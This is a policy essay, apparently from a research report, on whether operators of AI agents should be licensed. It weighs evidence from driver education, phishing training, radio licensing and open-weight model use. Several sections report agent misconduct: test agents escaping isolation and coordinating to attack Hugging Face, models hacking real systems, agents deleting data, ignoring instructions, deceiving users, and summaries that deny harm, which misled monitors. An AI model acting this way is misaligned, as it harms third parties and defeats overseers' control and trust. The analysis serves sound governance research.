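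Lain and colleagues did find that warnings on suspicious emails made people less likely to click. A button for reporting them also worked well, because a few alert employees could warn the whole company within minutes of a new attack. Neither measure relied on teaching every employee to be careful all the time.

These trials measure clicks rather than stolen money, and even a small reduction in clicks might prevent an expensive break-in. But a company with thousands of employees gains little if training lowers the failure rate from 10% to 9%, because an attacker usually needs only one person to fail.

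### What a license for agents could borrow

The strongest evidence favors a license that starts with tight limits and relaxes them in stages. A new operator might begin with one agent that has a low spending cap and needs the operator's approval each time it pays, publishes or deletes anything. After some months without a serious incident, the operator could run more agents with wider permissions. The furniture-rental owner would work up to fifty agents gradually instead of being allowed to run them all on the day they passed an exam.

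Limits on beginners are easier to enforce in software than in driving. A teenager can ignore a limit on passengers, and the police will seldom notice. A company that hosts a model can build a beginner's limits into the account so that the agent can't exceed them. The company also logs what the agent does, which makes it easier to require a clean record before someone advances. These limits would not bind a person who runs a downloaded model.

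Graduated licensing works because new drivers are much more dangerous than experienced ones. Their risk peaks in the first two or three months and takes up to two years to fall to adult levels. The comparison with agents is also weaker here because beginners may cause no more harm than anyone else, in which case restricting them would do little except slow them down. A major new model might also make experienced operators beginners again, and some limits should then return whenever the model changes.

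Short courses deserve much less confidence, especially the five to twelve hours of online study in *The AI Driver's Licence*. In the research that the National Safety Council reviewed, practical training consistently produced better knowledge and skills than lectures or online lessons, but even good training had an uncertain effect on injuries. The simulated office described earlier, in which an examiner makes an agent misbehave and watches how the operator responds, would probably work better than a multiple-choice test.

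Training might also work better for people who run agents than it has against phishing. Office workers have to be alert to every email, whereas the most valuable lessons for people who run agents concern decisions they make once, such as denying bank account access to the agent that reads outside email. Someone who sets this up properly is protected even when they are inattentive later, and an examiner or provider can check the settings directly. However, no trial has tested this idea, and owners may undo the settings as soon as they become inconvenient.

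Screening operators makes sense only if something identifiable about them predicts accidents. Repeated failure on a practical test may be one such predictor, given the results from Ohio. Earlier incidents may be another, but only if somebody records them. The gun studies suggest that requiring people to apply in person may deter some whom an online form would not, but many honest users would resent the extra time it takes.

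The earlier example assumed that a license would prevent 20% of the harm from operators' failings. Graduated licensing cut crashes among 16-year-olds by about 15%. Since driver error causes most crashes, it probably cut the harm from drivers' failings by between 15% and 20%. The assumed 20% is therefore near the top of what the best driving programs achieve, and they achieve it only among beginners. If beginners caused a third of the harm from operators' failings, an 18% reduction among them would reduce that harm by 6% overall. With the same coverage of 60% and share of 30%, the license would then prevent about 1.1% of all harm from agents, instead of 3.6%.

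Trials of driver education and phishing training suggest that a license consisting only of a course and an exam would have an effect of a few percent at most. A 3% effect would prevent about 0.5% of all harm. Screening could raise these figures if it worked as well as Connecticut's permits appear to have, but regulators would have to know in advance which operators were dangerous.

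## Do agent failures come from operators or from the systems?

Even the best exam can't prevent harm that no operator could have prevented. In the yardstick, the share is the part of the harm that comes from operators' own failings, and the earlier examples assumed it was 30%. Records of real incidents offer a rough check on that assumption. An incident can happen because an operator set an agent up badly or intended harm, because the model did something nobody asked for, or because an outsider attacked. Many incidents happened only because two or more of these causes combined, which makes them hard to sort.

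### Accidents among experts

Some of the worst accidents of 2026 happened to operators who would probably have passed any licensing exam. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents ran in an isolated environment, without the usual safeguards against hacking, because the company wanted to measure the most they could do (OpenAI, 2026). They got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

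*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what METR found when it read messages from OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with impossible tasks, but hadn't asked them to cheat or to take part in an attack. The agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and one opened a message board to ask for help. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and 700 joined the attack.

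The models' conduct was clearly a cause, but OpenAI had also missed chances to stop it. OpenAI's technical report describes two earlier warning signs. In May, agents used the same internal software to communicate in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. The report adds that the guardrails in OpenAI's products would have detected the attack as unsafe. According to The Decoder, the agents took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, and OpenAI took at least a week from the start of the trouble to work out that its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

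An exam could not have covered a flaw that nobody knew about. Preparing for one could have taught OpenAI's staff to investigate strange behavior promptly and to leave monitoring on when other safeguards are off, but they presumably knew that already. Whether a company acts on that knowledge depends on its procedures, which a regulator could examine before authorizing it to run such tests.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. One outside partner built all four exercises. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional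 target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped once it realized they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mostly blamed the set-up, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September, the company had rerun the models from different points in the incidents, with altered evidence, and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Clues that the attack was unauthorized made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue, but Mythos 5 hardly changed its behavior until it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Clearer instructions from the operator would therefore probably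 have restrained Opus 4.7, but perhaps not Mythos 5.

The harm required both the open connection and the model's reckless conduct. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, while a more cautious model would have left real systems alone even with the connection open. The shares of harm that operators and developers could have prevented can therefore add up to more than 100%. All four cases count toward the operators' share on the yardstick, because checking the connection before a test is a reasonable precaution.

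An individual license would still have changed little, since the people involved were specialists. In its July account, Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with its partner about internet access and says neither of them knew the connection was open. Requiring one named person to confirm the isolation before each test would address this more directly than an exam. But it wouldn't have helped in a case described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it for a series of unauthorized actions.

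### Accidents among ordinary users

Accidents among less specialized users tend to be simpler. The table lists four that Wang and colleagues discuss, with precautions a trained operator might have taken.

| Accident | What made it possible | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| In July 2025, the coding agent of the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database | The agent's development work and the live site shared a database | Give the agent a separate copy |
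| Claude Code deleted the live systems of the website DataTalks.Club | The agent could delete live systems and chose the wrong target | Require approval for deletions, and keep backups out of the agent's reach |
| An OpenClaw assistant deleted more than 200 emails | It condensed its record of the conversation and lost the instruction only to suggest deletions | Withhold the power to delete |
| An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet transferred $441,000 by mistake | An amount was in a different unit from the one the agent assumed | Cap the size of each transfer |

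None of these precautions requires much knowledge of AI, which is an argument for a short course. A researcher also found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, and an owner who knew about the problem could have restricted access. But precautions look more obvious after an accident, and the companies that make agents could build most of them in. For example, a platform could give every agent a separate copy of the database, so that users wouldn't need to learn to ask for one.

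The Replit user had tried to be careful by telling the agent many times not to change anything without permission. The OpenClaw user's instruction was sensible too. A course would have to teach people that telling an agent not to delete something is a much weaker safeguard than removing its ability to delete it.

Some accidents could happen even to a well-trained person. In one, an agent called Cowork copied placeholders that looked like a user's files, which were actually stored in Apple's iCloud, and then deleted the originals. When Wang and colleagues recreated the situation for two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, they repeated the mistake in all six attempts. The placeholders passed the user's own check, so a more diligent user might also have approved the deletion. A backup that the agent couldn't touch would have limited the damage.

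### Attackers and malicious operators

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert argues that the company's AI became part of the attack.

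The hackers intended harm, but Binance's set-up may have helped them. Yi He, its co-chief executive, said the theft might be linked to overly broad access rights the company granted when it introduced its internal AI tools, according to the Ukrainian news report *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026). Investigators had not yet established the final technical cause.

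If excessive access was to blame, licensing every employee who used the tool would have been a poor remedy, because most of them presumably couldn't change its permissions. Authorizing the company, or testing the person who approved those permissions, would fit the problem better. Binance has since tested its staff with simulated phishing and similar tricks. Seven people failed, and each was warned that they could lose their job if they failed again. These tests may make another fake interview less likely to succeed, but they don't change the tool's permissions.

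Sometimes the operator is the attacker. Smith (2025) reports that Anthropic thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns.

Such cases raise the share of failures caused by operators, but they do little to support requiring an exam, since a fraudster can study for one. Removing malicious operators helps, but Anthropic did this without a licensing system. A license that every provider checked could help further by preventing someone banned by one provider from moving to another.

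### Counting the causes

Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. They kept the 199 that they could verify and in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. Of these, 72 involved real-world harm, while the rest were mostly researchers' demonstrations and companies' tests. Only 10 of the 72 involved an attacker, and only two involved prompt injection. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products were prompt injection. An exam modeled on security research could therefore focus mostly on prompt injection, which has so far caused little of the reported real-world harm.

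The table sorts the 72 incidents by main cause. The last column is a rough judgment, not a finding of the study.

| Main cause | Incidents | Could the operator have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount | 23 | Often, by keeping live systems out of its reach |
| The agent could take a serious step without approval or a limit | 21 | Usually, by requiring approval or setting a limit |
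| The agent went beyond its task | 10 | Sometimes, with narrower permissions |
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 7 | Sometimes, with narrower permissions |
| Other | 11 | It varies |

If operators could have prevented only the incidents that came from missing approvals and limits, their share is 29%. Adding wrong-target cases raises it to 61%, and adding agents that exceeded their tasks or broke instructions raises it to 85%. The assumed 30% is therefore near the bottom of the range. If the share is 61%, and coverage stays at 60% and the effect at 6% as in the estimate from driving programs, a license would prevent about 2.2% of all harm instead of 1.1%.

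These percentages count incidents rather than harm. If the average incident cost $100,000 (an invented figure), all 72 would have cost $7.2 million, and the Binance theft was 875 times as large. Measured in money, the operators' share could depend almost entirely on whether investigators blame Binance's permissions.

The results also depend on which incidents are counted. Wang and colleagues left out cases with a malicious owner, so their figures exclude harm that operators intend. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses broader rules that also cover attacks on AI systems and cases in which a person acted on an AI's output. Of its 184 records of actual harm, 87 (47%) were safety failures with no attacker, compared with 86% in Wang and colleagues' collection. The registry still omits incidents that nobody disclosed.

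Neither collection can show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. If trained operators ran a hundred times as many agents as untrained operators did, they could appear in more incident reports and still have far fewer incidents per agent.

Wang and colleagues also tested the causes given in the reports. They built 108 simulations of 96 incidents, and almost all had a matched version that was identical except that the hazard was removed. In the Replit case, for example, the matched version used a temporary database instead of the live one. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1% of runs without it. Differences between the simulations explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, compared with only 2% for differences between the models.

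This supports licensing to some extent, because operators choose much of an agent's situation, including its task and what it can access. But they don't choose all of it, and some simulations involved malicious add-ons that a careful person might install in good faith. The comparison also understates the benefit of better models, because all five were recent. Older or weaker models caused the reported harm in 23 simulations where the five had caused none, so improvements in models have already prevented some of the mistakes that an exam might have covered.

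The simulations also give some idea of what to teach operators. Wang and colleagues took the simulations each model failed most often, with harm in 85% to 98% of runs, and changed one thing at a time. When the user's message repeated a rule, harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of runs. Making a safe method available barely helped on its own, but naming that method in the task cut harm to between 17% and 60% of runs.

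Across a wider set of simulations, defenses such as restricted credentials and spending caps limited harm to between 1% and 7% of runs. No harm occurred in the runs where a simulated user had to confirm actions. However, that user always approved only what the task specified, and real people are less reliable.

### Whether experience helps

No study yet appears to link operators' skill or training to how often their agents cause incidents. The closest evidence is about how people supervise agents and whether they notice mistakes.

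Anthropic's study of its users found that experienced people approve fewer steps in advance but interrupt more often. It didn't measure whether they had fewer accidents. The study also found that people supervised less on harder work. On the company's developer interface, people had some involvement in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks, but only 67% in complex ones. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes, so these figures are weak evidence about the staff's skill.

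A laboratory study comes closer to measuring skill. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly broken in two. In the other two, it contained a hidden fault but passed the automatic checks. Beginner programmers found and fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

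The sample of six beginners and seven advanced programmers is too small for the exact percentages to be reliable. But if the pattern holds, knowing the underlying work matters more than experience with agents. For an agent that reconciles accounts, an accountant's training would then be a better safeguard than a general license to run agents, and a rule that counted hours of agent use would measure the wrong thing.

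People were also poor judges of their own checking. In 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. This is an argument for having someone else test them, because people who supervise badly may not realize it.

Practice with feedback looks more promising. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got the feedback, so practice alone might explain the rise. Alertness seemed to fade fast. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This resembles the weak results of phishing training and suggests that an operator who passed an exam could become careless after a run of good work.

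### One person and thousands of agents

Checking agents' work becomes even harder when one person runs many agents. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes users checking this work by tedious manual methods and notes that common substitutes, such as automated tests of small pieces of code, scale poorly.

A rough calculation shows how many agents one person might be able to supervise. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions on its developer interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day, as in the earlier example of the furniture-rental firm, would take 1.6 irreversible ones. Someone who checked only those actions, for ten seconds each, could cover 1,800 agents in an eight-hour day. If each check took ten minutes, the limit would be 30 agents. Participants in the programming study spent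 an average of nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault, and under six where they missed it. Checking an email should be quicker than checking a program, but ten seconds is probably too short for anything complicated.

Nobody could have supervised the agents that attacked Hugging Face by reading everything they wrote. Reading the 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would have taken 194 hours, and the attack lasted two and a half days. Even searching the records afterwards requires software. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of internet access. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, which would have taken one person about 77 working years at a minute each. The company's first, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents, which happened in January and wasn't found until August.

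Reading only the agents' summaries would be faster but unreliable. In the simulations, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs. Monitoring software can also fail. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior.

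*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog by METR, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both deception and going beyond the task. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the catalog can't include incidents that nobody noticed. An operator of thousands of agents therefore needs to know how to choose monitors and hard limits that work even when the agents misreport what they did.

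Much of that work comes before the agents start. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described planning tasks with an agent and listing commands it may not run. Defenders of licensing can argue that people still make these choices even when the model misbehaves, and that the choices matter more as the number of agents grows. Someone who gives an agent too much access and copies those settings to 10,000 agents creates 10,000 hazards instead of one.

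Wang and colleagues' simulation of the events before the Hugging Face attack supports this reply. They ran 70 agents at a time and gave half of them a task that required a key they didn't have. When one line of the settings listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key used it to ask for help. When that line listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted anything. In another version, the instructions forbade the agents to message one another, but 39 of the 50 without a key posted anyway.

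It makes more sense to test the person who writes that line for thousands of agents than someone who runs a single agent. But that person may not be the one who launches the agents, so a license for the launcher could miss them. In Anthropic's exercises, an outside partner had built the environment with the open connection, and at Binance the crucial decision may have been how much access to give the company's tools. A qualification rule would have to cover the people who control what agents can reach, even if they never instruct an agent.

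## Can a license be enforced when anyone can download a model?

A license prevents harm only where someone can check it. In the yardstick, coverage is the fraction of agent activity that a license reaches, and it was set at 60% in the earlier examples. Providers of hosted models can check for a license on every request, but people can run downloaded models without anyone's permission. Realistic coverage therefore depends on how good and how popular the downloadable models are, and on whether anyone besides the provider can check.

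### How good the downloadable models are

In October 2026 the best models that anyone could download were well behind the best hosted ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index of general ability. The leading models with released weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both from Chinese companies, scored 32, below the 36 scored by Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's lesser models. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 and beat every hosted model on one of the index's nine tests. Its maker had promised to release the weights but had not yet done so.

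The gap between the best hosted model and the best open-weight one was 3 points on the previous version of the index and 12, counting Kimi, on the new one. It widened because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, and 60% of the index now relies on questions or answers that are not public. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern, with open-weight models trailing by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so public scores probably make downloadable models look closer to the frontier than they are.

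Hacking ability matters more for licensing than general ability does, and open-weight models lag hosted ones by less time in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open-weight models in July 2026 matched hosted models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, a running record kept by the research group Epoch AI, put the lag at six to seven months in October. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". That is compatible with both estimates, since the strongest models improved a great deal in those months.

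One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test doesn't show that either model could break into a well-protected company. It does show that built-in safeguards matter little, because when DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused a task, the testers asked again until it agreed.

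A model can also be dangerous when it is months behind the best models. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### How widely people use them

Businesses took up open-weight models quickly in 2026. The usual measure is tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At the data company Databricks, open-weight models handled 7.3% of business customers' tokens in July and 30.9% by November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). Vercel runs a gateway that connects companies' software to many different models, and its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows open-weight models rising from 11% of tokens in April to 29% in June. By August they had 56% of tokens but only 14% of spending (Vaughan-Nichols,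 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*). Low prices explain much of this growth, but the models had also become more useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

*LLM Rankings* from OpenRouter, another gateway, shows that one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 78 trillion tokens in a week in early December, almost eight times as many as Claude Opus 5.5.

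These figures cover only part of model use, and Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". Gateways attract developers who shop around on price, and their data omits people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Token counts also measure volume rather than risk. A cheap model that sorts a million invoices uses far more tokens than an agent that empties one bank account.

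These figures all count models that a company runs for its customers. A firm that uses DeepSeek's model through Databricks hasn't downloaded anything, and Databricks could check the firm's license just as Anthropic could. Lambert notes that one specialist host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customized open-weight models alone. Nobody can check the licenses of people who run models for themselves, and nobody measures how much of this use there is.

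### Who could check

At least five kinds of company stand between an operator and the harm an agent might do.

| Who checks | What the check reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Every agent that runs on the developer's servers | Open-weight models, and accounts that people share or steal |
| Company that hosts open-weight models for others | People who want a cheap model without running it themselves | Private computers, and hosts in other countries |
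| Cloud company that rents out chips | People who run a large downloaded model, or many copies of one | Anyone who owns enough hardware |
| Site that distributes weights | The first download | Every copy after that |
| Bank, website or other service | Any agent that asks for service, whatever model it runs on | Agents that pose as people, break in, or act only on the operator's own systems |

The developer sees the most because it can check a license at every request and watch what the agent does. Some developers already run what amounts to a private licensing system.

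### Private licenses to hack

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict how much their models will help with hacking. These restrictions also obstruct people whose job is to find security flaws before criminals do, so both companies let those professionals apply for fuller access.

OpenAI launched its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. An individual who verifies their identity gets fewer refusals on defensive work, and a company can request access for a whole team. At the launch, OpenAI sent suspicious-looking requests to a weaker model, and users could regain access to the stronger one by verifying their identity. A more permissive tier was available by invitation. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, for applicants who proved their identity and showed that they worked in security. Approved users still may not write malware, steal data or test a system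 without its owner's permission. OpenAI also warned that it might limit access for customers whose contracts stop it from keeping records of their use, because it can't supervise that use without records.

Anthropic started with a much narrower group. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to about a dozen named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and some 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Ordinary customers could not apply for it. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public with filters that block high-risk hacking requests, and opened a Cyber Verification Program for professionals who need the model for work such as finding vulnerabilities or testing a client's defenses.

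Both companies exclude some people regardless of their skill or purpose. Neither offers its service in China, Russia or North Korea, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies that are majority-owned from such countries, wherever they operate. To use some of OpenAI's models, software developers must also verify their identity with a government ID from a supported country. Each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days, which makes it harder to create a series of fake organizations.

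Appeals are the weakest part of this private system. A user can ask either company to reconsider a ban, but that same company decides the appeal. American pilots can appeal the FAA's decisions to a separate agency. A security researcher who had embarrassed OpenAI by publishing a flaw in its products might reasonably want the same right. A state license could provide it. If every provider accepted the same license, an honest applicant would have to prove their identity only once, and someone whose license was revoked couldn't move to a competitor.

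These programs show that a provider can check identity and purpose on a large scale. They don't test whether the applicant can run an agent safely, so they're much closer to the screening of gun owners than to a driving test. A fraudster who works for a real security company might pass. Most importantly, the checks apply only to the provider's own servers.

### Chips and downloads

People who download a model still need a computer powerful enough to run it, and many will rent one. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins, and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety suggest that agents might have to show identification before renting AI chips (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). Cloud companies could likewise ask human customers for a license before renting them chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have made American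 cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers.

This check would work best against large operations, because running 10,000 agents on a downloaded model takes far more computing power than most people own. It would miss smaller operators. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reports that an open-weight model Meta released in October, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. Cloud companies also struggle to tell what customers are doing on rented machines, such as whether they are running agents or forecasting the weather.

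Sites that distribute model weights could require a license for each download. Hugging Face already lets developers require people to identify themselves or accept conditions before downloading a model. But one licensed person can share the file with everyone else. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public file-sharing network.

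Governments could instead forbid the release of dangerous weights, which would be a form of product approval. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary review of models for hacking risk also leaves out open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Restrictions would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

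### Checks by the bank, website or service

An agent on a private computer still needs outside services to do most of what people want from it. It needs a bank to pay a supplier and the gym's website to book a class. If the bank refuses agents whose operators have no license, the refusal applies equally to agents running on Claude and agents running on a downloaded model. A check by the receiving service is therefore the only one of the five that can bind operators who run their own models on their own machines.

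*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that organizations should admit only registered agents. This would shut out unlicensed agents, as well as copies that have no operator to license. The paper cites an October 2026 report by Anthropic that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data center.

Part of the technology for this already exists. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* describes a standard called Web Bot Auth. The company behind an automated visitor signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key in a registry. An impostor that merely claims to be Anthropic's software would fail this check, because it can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Commercial versions go further, and theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* reports that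 in April 2026 the credit agency Experian launched a service that ties an agent to a consumer whose identity it has verified and issues a token for each transaction.

*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that today's protocols can prove that an agent exists and that someone gave it technical access, but not who is legally responsible for it. British finance has the same gap. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the review for the FCA's board, firms will need to know who authorized an agent and within what limits, but the UK has no definition of an agent's identity. If each industry creates its own definition, an agent might need different credentials for every bank.

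### Identifying agents without naming their owners

Hadfield and colleagues describe a system, designed at a workshop in August 2026, that would let someone harmed by an agent trace it to a responsible person without revealing that person's identity to every website. Suppose the owner of the furniture-rental firm wants an agent to buy sofas.

The owner registers with an independent registry, which confirms the owner's identity and links the agent to that identity. The registry then issues the agent a code, much like a number plate. The codes are "pairwise", which in identity systems normally means that each service sees a different code, so two sofa suppliers couldn't compare records to find out that they share a customer. A supplier can see that the registry vouches for the agent, but not whose agent it is.

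The supplier would ask for more information when more is at stake. For a catalog request, it might not check identity at all. For a $20,000 order, it could query the agent's profile, which would list the model it runs on, what it is allowed to do, who approved those permissions and, where necessary, who owns it. If the agent cheated the supplier, the supplier could take the code to the registry and, after due legal process, learn the owner's name.

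The workshop's design doesn't include a license, but one would be simple to add. The profile could also record whether the responsible person has a valid license, and the bank or supplier would receive a yes or no without the person's name. Hadfield and colleagues believe that industry could start without new legislation. But getting services to require a license would almost certainly take a law, because a shop that turns away unlicensed agents loses sales to one that accepts them.

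In *Agents, Inc*, Kevin Werbach (2026) tries to solve this problem with rewards instead of a mandate. He proposes a three-tier register of agents.

| Tier | What the operator provides | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Enough to give the agent a unique identifier | The legal system can see that the agent exists |
| Standard | A defined set of facts about the agent | Legal protections, as a reason to register voluntarily |
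| Full | A surety bond, and a contract that settles how to resolve disputes | Money for victims, and a basis for insurance |

A surety bond is a promise by a third party to pay if the operator doesn't. It would help with operators who couldn't pay for damage themselves, because the company issuing the bond would want to know how an operator runs agents before risking its own money. Werbach expects registration to give insurers the information they need to set prices. None of the tiers requires an exam. Voluntary registration tends to attract people who were already careful, so a low accident rate among registered agents wouldn't prove that registration made anyone safer.

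False registrations are a problem for any such system. IETF's draft standard *Agent Identity Registry* (2026) would tie each agent's identity to a physical security chip that nobody can copy, so a thousand false identities would require a thousand devices. At $50 each, the devices would cost $50,000, enough to discourage a spammer but not the hackers who robbed Binance.

### What these checks can't stop

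A service can refuse an agent only if the agent requests access, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't. Malware written on a private computer faces no check until someone uses it. Many accidents, such as the Replit agent's deletion of a customer database, happen entirely within the operator's own systems, where there is no outside party to demand a license.

Agents could also get around a license requirement by using cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues warn that agents shut out of banks could turn to it, since it has no built-in identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. They suggest that developers train models to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a human has approved them. That would restrain hosted models, but someone who had downloaded a model could train it to stop refusing.

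An agent can also pretend to be a person. If it books a gym class through an ordinary web browser with its owner's password, the booking looks like any other customer's. If only agents must show a license, their operators have a reason to pass them off as people. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, for example, needed an account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and GitHub could have demanded a license from it. But the operator could have opened the account as a human volunteer. To catch that, GitHub would have to make every volunteer prove they were human, which would burden people who have never run an agent.

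### Citizens band radio

The United States has tried licensing millions of radio users who could buy their equipment in a shop. In 1958 the FCC opened channels near 27 MHz for short-range private use, later called citizens band, or CB, radio. Users needed a license but took no exam. Fuel shortages and a national 55-mile-an-hour speed limit came in 1973 and 1974. Truck drivers used CB to find fuel and warn one another about police, and millions of other people bought sets.

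Shops sold CB radios without asking for a license. Many users never applied for one and went by nicknames on the air instead of call signs. The FCC couldn't pursue so many anonymous people over small offenses. It tried to make compliance easier by cutting the fee from $20 to $4 in 1975, letting buyers fill in their own temporary permit, and dropping the fee in 1977. Applications reached nearly a million in the busiest month, and the FCC struggled to process them. In 1983 it abolished the individual license but kept its limits on equipment, such as a four-watt cap on ordinary transmitters.

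Lowering the license fee led more people to apply, so the low compliance was partly due to cost and delay. But with no exam and no license check when a radio was sold, the license had never taught anyone anything or kept anyone off the air. Once it was easy for everyone to get, the FCC had little reason to enforce it. A five-minute online registration for everyone who runs an agent could go unenforced for the same reason.

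Amateur radio, which uses nearby frequencies, kept its license requirement. Under a 2019 agreement between the FCC and ARRL, the national amateur association, trained volunteers monitor the bands, write to operators who break the rules, and refer the worst cases to the FCC. Amateurs help because interference spoils a hobby they have put time and money into, and because call signs let them identify whom to write to. They also had to pass an exam, and tend to resent people who didn't. Most people who run agents have no comparable stake in how strangers run theirs. The nearest equivalents are probably the volunteers who maintain free software, as Shambaugh does, and the companies whose sites agents visit. They could report bad conduct if agents carried identifiers and someone acted on the reports.

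Licensing is easier to enforce for hosted AI than it was for CB radio. A shop dealt with a buyer only once, at the sale, while an AI provider handles every request and can cut off a user at any time. Downloaded models are much closer to CB radios in this respect.

### Homemade guns

Homemade firearms show how people can bypass a licensing system when they no longer need a dealer. US federal law generally allows people to make a gun for their own use without a license or a serial number. For years, companies sold kits with a nearly finished frame that buyers could complete at home without a background check. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these unserialized guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The 2021 figure was still only about 4% of the roughly half a million tracing requests the government receives each year.

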